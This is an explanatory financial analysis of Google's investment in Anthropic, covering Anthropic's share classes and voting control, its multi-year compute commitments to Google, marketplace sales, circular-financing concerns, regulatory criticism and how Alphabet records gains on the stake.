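Google's shares give it almost no formal power over Anthropic. They carry no vote on ordinary matters, and the co-founders and an independent trust choose all the directors. Google has more leverage as a supplier, because Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum of about $121.3 billion with it by July 2033 and sells Claude through Google's cloud. There is no public evidence that Google has used this leverage to change what Anthropic does.

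### Who controls the votes?

Anthropic has five classes of stock, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026):

| Class | Holder | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote together | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
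| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

How much stock someone owns therefore has little to do with how much say they have. The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. Google owns slightly more, 1.77 billion shares, but has no general vote.

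Google would not gain power if the co-founders fell out or left, because the decision would pass to the Class A holders, who don't include Google. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears if the number of co-founders at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its public mission. It describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which should rule out anyone with a financial interest in Google's investment. Four of the five seats are filled, one by Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. The co-founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz, but Google has no part in that either.

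Anthropic told a US court in 2025 that Google had no board seat and no right to appoint an observer, and nothing reported from the IPO filings suggests this has changed. The British competition authority found in 2024 that Google could consult with Anthropic's management. It is unclear whether Google kept that right after the listing.

### What votes does the law still give Class N holders?

The cover of Anthropic's S-1 says that Class N shares have no vote "except as otherwise required by law", without listing the exceptions. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and the main exception is in section 242(b)(2) of that state's General Corporation Law. It gives each class of stock a separate vote on certain changes to a company's charter, even if the shares normally carry no vote. The changes are:

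- an increase or decrease in the number of shares the company may issue in that class, unless the charter waives this vote;
- a change in the shares' par value, a nominal amount that has little practical importance;
- a change that harms the class by altering its powers, preferences or special rights.

The last of these matters most to Google. For example, it should prevent Anthropic from removing the right of Class N shares to convert to Class A on a sale, unless holders of a majority of the Class N shares agree.

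Delaware's courts read the rule narrowly. In January 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled against non-voting stockholders of Fox and Snap, who had demanded a separate vote on charter changes that protected company officers from some lawsuits. The court found that the right to sue belonged to stockholders in general and was not a special right of their class. Holders of non-voting stock also generally cannot vote to elect directors or approve a merger.

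Google could not win a Class N vote alone. Google, Amazon and the other six buyers in the private sale own at least 3.9 billion Class N shares, and Google owns about 45% of those. Google's percentage of the whole class is probably lower, because Anthropic put another 847 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, and Microsoft and Nvidia may hold some from earlier investments. If all of these are counted, Google has about a third of the class. Google and Amazon together almost certainly have a majority, so they could block a change that harmed Class N.

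### Would the shares give a buyer power?

Google cannot vote its Class N shares, but it can sell them to people who value the vote, because the shares generally gain one when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

Even a single buyer of all 1.77 billion of Google's shares would have little voting power. Anthropic has roughly 8 to 9 billion Class A shares outstanding, judging from its total share count and the known Class N holdings. The buyer would own 16% to 18% of the enlarged class, but the whole class has only 49.9% of the vote, so the buyer would have 8% or 9% of the total vote. The Class F share would still hold a majority.

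Google could in theory put pressure on Anthropic by threatening to sell its shares. Its holding is about 1.6 times the size of the public offering, including the underwriters' extra shares, so a quick sale would probably push the price down. A lower price would hurt Anthropic's employees, who own stock, and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. But Google would also get less for the shares it sold.

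### What has Anthropic promised to buy from Google?

Anthropic must pay Google at least about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033. That averages nearly $1.4 billion a month, or $16.5 billion a year, although the actual payments may start lower and rise. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, the average minimum payment would equal about a quarter of revenue.

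If Anthropic uses less capacity than it expected and spends less than the minimum, it owes Google the difference, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. Zinner compared the terms with those of Anthropic's other large computing contracts:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least about $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
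| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Until May 2033 | Only after a similar breach, but it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The Google and SpaceXAI contracts have almost the same stated value, but Anthropic could leave SpaceXAI after spending a fraction of that amount. It can't leave Google just because it found a cheaper supplier or overestimated demand.

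Google's minimum also grew while Anthropic was preparing its IPO, from about $114.5 billion in the S-1 of October 26 to about $121.3 billion in the final prospectus three weeks later.

Separately, Anthropic has committed to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives and how the suppliers deploy it. Google is one of several suppliers and its portion is not public, so adding the whole estimate to the $121.3 billion would overstate what Google will receive. Anthropic will still rely on Google's technology for all of this capacity, because Google designed the chips, whoever supplies them.

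Google is still far from Anthropic's only source of computing. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is about 14% of the $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments it reported in November. It had already disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in its October filing, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

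### How much does Anthropic sell through Google?

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud account they already have. The cloud provider bills the customer through its marketplace, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

EconoTimes reported how much of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined:

| Period | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
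| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 48% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 44% |

The last two rows imply that the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was thus becoming somewhat less dependent on the marketplaces, though it still earned about $14.6 billion through them in nine months. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, reports that the fees Anthropic paid these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

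None of these figures measures Google's sales of Claude. If most marketplace sales of Claude go through Amazon, Google has little power as a distributor. If Google stopped offering Claude, customers could also move to another cloud or buy directly from Anthropic, although some would have to renegotiate contracts or change their software.

### How invested money returns as cloud revenue

Google buys stock in Anthropic, which also pays Google for computing. Critics call this circular financing because some of the invested money may return to Google as payments that it records as new revenue.

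Suppose Google buys $10 billion of stock, Anthropic spends all of it on Google's cloud, and the computing costs Google $6 billion to provide. Google then has:

- cloud revenue of $10 billion and a cloud profit of $4 billion;
- stock that cost $10 billion;
- $6 billion less cash than before, because it paid out 10, received 10 and spent 6 on the service.

Google has in effect exchanged computing that cost it $6 billion for $10 billion of stock. The trade is legitimate and the computing is real, but outsiders can misread the revenue. The cloud sale adds to Google's profit, while the stock purchase does not reduce it, because Google records the stock as an asset. Someone who looks only at the cloud business might conclude that demand had grown by $10 billion, when Google itself supplied the money.

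Google's revenue from selling computing to Anthropic reflects genuine demand if Anthropic would have bought it without Google's investment, with money from its customers or other investors.

#### Was Google's money needed?

Anthropic probably depended on investors such as Google in its early years. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner, so at least half of that spending had to come from investors or lenders. Google was one of the largest of these. The FTC's staff reported in January 2025 that the partnerships it studied required AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, but it did not give the terms of Google's contract.

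The case is much weaker for 2026. In the first half of the year, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9 billion, or 55% of its revenue. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Google had invested about $23 billion of the $141 billion. Without Google's money, and with everything else unchanged, Anthropic would still have had $108 billion, so it could easily have paid its Google bills from its revenue and other investors' money.

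The size of the contract points the same way. Google has invested about $33 billion in total:

33 ÷ 121.3 = 27%

So even if every dollar Google invested went back to it, the money would cover only about a quarter of the minimum payments. Drawing the last $10 billion of Google's financing would raise the share to 35%. Customers and other investors have to pay for the rest.

The main risk is that Anthropic's growth slows sharply. Its total commitments are several times larger than its cash, even after the IPO. Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital argued before the listing that Anthropic had to grow substantially to meet them, EconoTimes reported. If growth slowed sharply, Anthropic might again need investors to help pay its suppliers, and some of those investors would be the suppliers themselves. Google would then face losses on both its shares and payments from a major customer.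 The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) raised a wider concern, that an AI downturn would also hurt people who own no AI stocks.

#### What the figures leave out

The share of Google's cloud revenue that comes from Anthropic is not public. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the SEC in 2026. It found 18 relationships, counting Google's stake and its cloud contract separately. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Readers therefore can't use the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to check Anthropic's account of what it pays Google.

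The minimum is also a commitment covering more than seven years, and it does not show what Anthropic has paid so far or how much profit Google makes on the work. Because cash is interchangeable, nobody can trace a particular dollar from Google's investment to a cloud bill, and the figures can only show whether Anthropic had enough money from other sources to pay it.

### The conflicts of interest

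In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the conflicts that arise from its cloud partners' overlapping roles "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lichtenberg reported three specific concerns from the filing:

- When computing is scarce, the cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".
- They may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete with it.
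- Selling Claude gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate".

Companies list many possible problems in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if one of those problems occurs. The warnings are therefore evidence that Anthropic's lawyers considered these conflicts plausible. They are not evidence that Google has ever delayed Anthropic's computing or misused its information.

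While the FTC was studying the partnerships, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the agreement, that neither Google nor Amazon could obtain the weights of Anthropic's models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or copy much of the model. Another source said Microsoft did have access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. The report is at least two years old and relies on unnamed people, but it suggests that Anthropic negotiated more independence from its investors than OpenAI did.

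### Lina Khan's criticism

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about (Lichtenberg). She had opened the FTC's inquiry in January 2024 to find out whether such investments let dominant companies "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*). The next month she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for their money (Axios, 2024, *FTC chair Khan*).

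Google's record on those three conditions is mixed. It has no known board seat, and Anthropic buys computing from several of its rivals. The condition on cloud spending fits best. Google's 2026 investment and its new computing contract with Anthropic came within weeks of each other, and Anthropic's access to further Google funding depends partly on conditions in its computing agreements with third parties. This does not prove that Google refused to invest unless Anthropic bought its services, since Anthropic needed both money and chips and may have preferred to negotiate them together.

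Neither Google nor Anthropic is known to have answered Khan's remark directly. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the conflicts exist, so the disagreement is mainly about how serious they are. Anthropic's best defense is its 2025 statement to the court that Google was a minority investor without votes or exclusive rights to Anthropic's products. Google has said that Anthropic chose Google's chips on their merits. Both statements address whether Google controls Anthropic, but they are less helpful on Khan's point about conflicts, because a supplier that competes with its customer has a conflict of interest even if it doesn't control that customer.

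### Does influence come from the shares or the computing?

Google's influence over Anthropic comes mostly from supplying it with computing. Without the supply contracts and marketplace sales, Google would be a large investor with no general vote, and Anthropic would have little reason to consult it. Anthropic would still owe Google the same minimum payments and need Google's chips even if Google sold its stock.

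Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which Lichtenberg compares with these stakes, worked similarly. Microsoft bought non-voting stock in a struggling competitor and promised to keep making Office for Apple's computers. Apple's need for Office gave Microsoft far more influence than the stock did.

Google's shareholding and its role as a supplier are partly connected, though. Its early investments came with a cloud partnership, which helped Anthropic gain experience with TPUs. Software written for one type of chip takes work to move to another, so the investments may have helped create the dependence that now gives Google its leverage. Owning stock also gives Google a reason not to abuse that leverage, since it would bear part of any loss it caused Anthropic.

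Formal rights are also a poor guide to who has influence in a crisis. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft, the largest of those investors and OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, had no seat on the board. Google could similarly tell Anthropic's directors its views without having a vote, and they would have good reason to listen to a supplier they couldn't quickly replace.

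So far, Anthropic has acted as if it can disregard Google's interests. It sells models that compete directly with Gemini, and it has signed large computing contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which compete with Google. Google's contract with Anthropic gives Google no obvious way to punish this. Anthropic must make minimum payments, but it could end the agreement if Google seriously failed to deliver.

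Google has more freedom over what the contract does not already cover, such as extra capacity at short notice, early access to new chips and prices after 2033. This matters less if Anthropic can buy computing elsewhere. Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to supply about $3.1 billion of computing a month from December 2026, more than twice the average minimum under the Google contract. But from early 2027, SpaceXAI can cancel on 90 days' notice. If it did, Google would be one of the few companies large enough to replace that capacity in time.

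## What has the stake been worth to Google?

Google had put about $33 billion into Anthropic by the end of the IPO, and at the offer price of $83 its shares were worth about $147 billion, a paper gain of about $114 billion. At the December 3, 2026 price of $118.86, the shares were worth about $210 billion and the gain was about $177 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already reported well over half of the $114 billion gain as profit by the end of June, without having to sell any shares.

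### Which investments produced the gain?

The money Google invested before 2026 was about a tenth of what it paid in total, but it accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain at the IPO price. The table uses estimated share counts for each purchase and rounded dollar amounts.

| Purchase | Cost | Shares | Value at $83 | Gain at $83 | Gain at $118.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | $3.4 billion | 1.09 billion | $91 billion | $87 billion | $127 billion |
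| April 2026 | $10 billion | 386 million | $32 billion | $22 billion | $36 billion |
| May 2026 | $10 billion | 170 million | $14 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| November 2026 | $10 billion | 120 million | $10 billion | None | $4 billion |
| Total | $33 billion | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | $114 billion | $177 billion |

At the IPO price, Google's older shares were worth about 27 times what it paid for them, and the shares it bought in 2026 were worth less than twice what it paid. The total gain is more certain than these two multiples, because Anthropic disclosed how many shares Google owns but not how many it bought in each round.

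The December price comes from *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), which the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 published during that day's trading. The report put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion. That figure counts only outstanding shares, unlike the $1.5 trillion reported at the IPO.

The value of Google's stake has changed quickly since Anthropic's listing. The stock fell to $73.85 in the week after its debut and closed at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). It reached $123.18 on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Google's stake was worth about $131 billion at the low and $218 billion at the high, a difference of $87 billion, or more than two and a half times the total Google has invested.

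### How can Alphabet report a profit without selling?

A private company's shares have no daily market price, so Alphabet records most of its private holdings at what it paid and revalues them when someone buys the same or similar shares of the company at a new price. It also lowers the value if a holding is impaired, meaning it has lost value for some other reason. Accountants call this method the measurement alternative. Each change counts toward net income through "other income (expense), net", a line of the income statement separate from the operating business.

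Google's April purchase shows how this works:

1. Google paid $10 billion for about 386 million shares, at $25.91 each. Alphabet recorded them at $10 billion.
2. In May, investors in the Series H round paid $58.90 a share.
3. At that price Google's April shares were worth about $22.7 billion, so Alphabet could add about $12.7 billion to its profit before tax.

The value Google records for its stake doesn't change between funding rounds, even if Anthropic's business improves or deteriorates a great deal. Google therefore records its gains in large jumps, in the quarters when Anthropic raises money.

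In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Willens, who criticized this system, finding it "interesting" that investors could influence the value of their own assets by doing business with the company they owned. The concern is reasonable when the investor itself sets a higher price, but it applies less to Google's purchases in 2026. In April Google paid the price other investors had set in February, and in May it supplied only $10 billion of a $65 billion round.

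### What about convertible notes?

Different rules apply to convertible notes. US lenders often classify them as available-for-sale securities, in which case they record changes in the notes' value on a separate line in shareholders' equity rather than in profit, until the notes convert or the lender sells them. A conversion can therefore add years of gains to profit at once. According to Nolan, Amazon's conversion of some of its notes contributed to its $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026.

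It is unclear how Alphabet classified Google's early Anthropic notes. But in its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) listed, for the end of 2025, only $859 million of unrealized gains that were not counted in profit. These were all on deposits and ordinary bonds, so they included no large gain on Anthropic notes.

Alphabet treats the money it may still have to provide as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on another asset, here Anthropic's stock. At the end of June, it reported a $20 billion commitment to an unnamed private company. The commitment is conditional on operational and financial milestones through 2030, and Alphabet could fund it through notes or equity. The amount and terms match those of the Google financing facility.

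Alphabet valued this contract at minus $457 million and recorded a loss of that size. The small figure is a clue to the undisclosed conversion price. A right to insist on buying $20 billion of stock at the February price would have been worth roughly $25 billion after the May round, so Google evidently had no such right. This doesn't prove that the conversion price follows the market, since a low fixed price would also be worth little to Google if Anthropic could decline to draw the money.

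### The effect on Alphabet's results

Alphabet's quarterly gains on equity securities, which cover all its shareholdings, grew from about $10 billion in early 2025 to $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet recorded a loss the following quarter. It does not publish Anthropic's share of these figures, so the last column gives an estimate, calculated by multiplying Google's estimated number of shares by the change in share price between Anthropic's funding rounds.

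| Quarter | Gain or loss on all equity securities | Estimated part from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $9.8 billion | Less than $2 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $1.3 billion | Little or none |
| Q3 2025 | $10.7 billion | About $9 billion |
| Q4 2025 | Less than $12.3 billion | Probably little |
| Q1 2026 | $36.9 billion | About $13 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $99.0 billion | About $49 billion |
| Q3 2026 | −$8.66 billion | Probably little or none |

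Most of Alphabet's gain on private holdings in the first quarter of 2025 came from its shares in SpaceX, the rocket company. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, attributed $8 billion to SpaceX, which leaves less than $2 billion for all the other private holdings. Fortune also reported that the $36.9 billion gain in early 2026 was more than triple the previous record, so the gain in the fourth quarter of 2025 must have been less than $12.3 billion.

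In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $183 billion. Alphabet attributed most of its $12.8 billion of other income that quarter to unrealized gains on private holdings, and its Anthropic stake alone could account for most of those gains.

The stake's effect on Alphabet's profits became very large in 2026. Molla's *Google’s business did great* reported that net income rose 81% to $62.6 billion in the first quarter. In the second quarter, the $99 billion gain added $77.1 billion to net income after tax. It contributed $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share, according to Fortune (2026), so the rest of the company earned $2.85 a share.

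In the third quarter, Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, but its net income fell 24% to $26.47 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributed the fall largely to an $8.66 billion loss on equity securities, compared with a $10.73 billion gain a year earlier. The loss cut earnings per share by $0.55, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026).

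### How much of the $99 billion came from Anthropic?

Anthropic probably accounts for about half of the second-quarter gain. Google owned about 1.48 billion shares before the May round, and the price rose from $25.91 to $58.90:

1.48 billion × ($58.90 − $25.91) = $48.8 billion

This estimate can be checked against Alphabet's report, which shows that Alphabet revalued $87.9 billion of its private holdings during the quarter. Google's 1.48 billion shares were worth almost the same amount, $87.2 billion, at the May price. The match could be partly luck, because Alphabet adjusts for the particular rights its shares carry and may have revalued other companies too.

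The same number supports the inference that Google bought $10 billion of stock in May. Alphabet would not have needed to revalue shares it had just bought at the new price. If Google had owned all 1.65 billion shares before the round, the revalued amount should have been about $97 billion. The funding commitment also fell from $30 billion at the end of March to $20 billion at the end of June, according to 董's *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*, a Chinese-language article relaying Bloomberg's reporting.

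SpaceX probably accounts for most of the other half of the $99 billion gain. SpaceX was private at the end of 2025 but had listed by the end of June, when Alphabet's shares in it were worth $94.1 billion. Private holdings produced $77.4 billion of the gain, and listed and other holdings produced $21.4 billion. The gain from private holdings is about $29 billion more than the estimated gain from Anthropic, and SpaceX's rise in value before it listed could explain much of the difference.

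Alphabet's cumulative figures give a wider range. By the end of June, Alphabet had recorded $85.7 billion of upward adjustments on companies that were still private, counted from when it first invested in them. At the end of 2025, the equivalent total for all its private holdings, including SpaceX, was $44.5 billion. The companies that stayed private must therefore have added between $41.2 billion and $85.7 billion in the first half of 2026, depending on how much of the $44.5 billion was theirs. The estimates for Anthropic in the two quarters total about $62 billion, which is within that range.

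Anthropic was also the largest part of the $124.3 billion of private holdings on Alphabet's books at the end of June. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the total was "mainly" Anthropic, but the headline of 董's article wrongly gave the whole $124 billion as the value of the stake. At the May price, Google's shares were worth about $97 billion. Nolan's early June estimate of $135 billion was also too high, because it exceeded the value of Alphabet's entire private portfolio.

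The third-quarter loss probably had little to do with Anthropic. 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), a Chinese news report, linked the loss to holdings like SpaceX and Anthropic, without separating their effects. But Anthropic held no funding round between May and the end of September, and an impairment is hard to imagine weeks before an IPO at a higher price. SpaceX had a market price every day, and a fall of about 9% in its shares would have been enough to cause the whole loss.

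### What is the $117 billion gain?

Lichtenberg wrote at the time of the IPO that Alphabet had reported a $117 billion unrealized gain "on its private stake". In context this appears to mean its stake in Anthropic, but the figure is too large. By the end of June, Alphabet's upward adjustments on all the private holdings it still had came to $85.7 billion, and Google's gain on Anthropic was about $74 billion. Anthropic's next known price was set at the IPO, after the third quarter had ended.

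The $117 billion more likely covers all of Alphabet's private holdings in the first nine months of 2026, including SpaceX before it listed. Those holdings gained $114.2 billion in the first half, so another $3 billion in the third quarter would bring the total to $117 billion. Lichtenberg's figure for Amazon in the same paragraph also covers private investments over nine months. The similarity to Google's $114 billion gain at the IPO price is a coincidence.

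### What changes now that Anthropic is listed?

Alphabet can now value its Anthropic stake using the stock's market price instead of waiting for a funding round. It revalues listed shares at the end of every quarter and includes the whole change since the previous quarter in its profit. Google's Class N shares are not traded, so Alphabet will probably use the Class A price. It already values its SpaceX shares at the quoted price, even though it can't yet sell them freely.

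The fourth quarter of 2026 will bring both the jump from the May price and the stock's movements since the IPO into Alphabet's results. If Alphabet made no adjustment in the third quarter, the pre-tax gain would depend on the price on December 31 as follows:

| Anthropic's price on December 31 | Alphabet's fourth-quarter gain |
|---|---|
| $73.85 (the low in November) | About $24 billion |
| $83.00 (the IPO price) | About $40 billion |
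| $118.86 (December 3) | About $103 billion |

At the December 3 price, Alphabet's gain on Anthropic alone would be larger than its gain on all its shareholdings in the record second quarter. If the price then fell in early 2027, Alphabet would record a loss, even if the stock were still worth far more than Google paid for it.

### Can Google turn the gain into cash?

Google can sell only gradually, because a lock-up bars Anthropic's existing holders from selling most of their stock for a time after the IPO. The lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that options, staff awards and notes could still become. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gave the first release dates from the prospectus, for all holders together:

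| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

More shares are released after each earnings report over the next year. The releases include Class N stock, but Google's portion is not public. The first four releases total about 1.3 billion shares, fewer than the 1.77 billion Google owns, so Google could not sell its whole stake before Anthropic publishes its annual results, even if every released share were Google's.

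The 120 million shares from the private sale also generally can't be resold to the public until late May 2027. US securities law generally requires buyers of unregistered stock to hold it for at least six months first.

Even without these restrictions, Google would find it hard to sell quickly, because its holding is about twice the 857 million shares that traded on the first day. It would also owe tax. Alphabet recorded tax of about 22% on its second-quarter gain, and at that rate the $114 billion gain at the IPO price would be about $89 billion after tax.

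Selling the stake would bring Alphabet cash but little new profit, because it has already recorded the earlier gains and would add only the difference between the sale price and the value on its books. Almost none of its investment profits so far have come from sales. In the first half of 2026, it reported $135.9 billion of gains on equity securities, while the securities it sold had earned it $992 million over the whole time it owned them.
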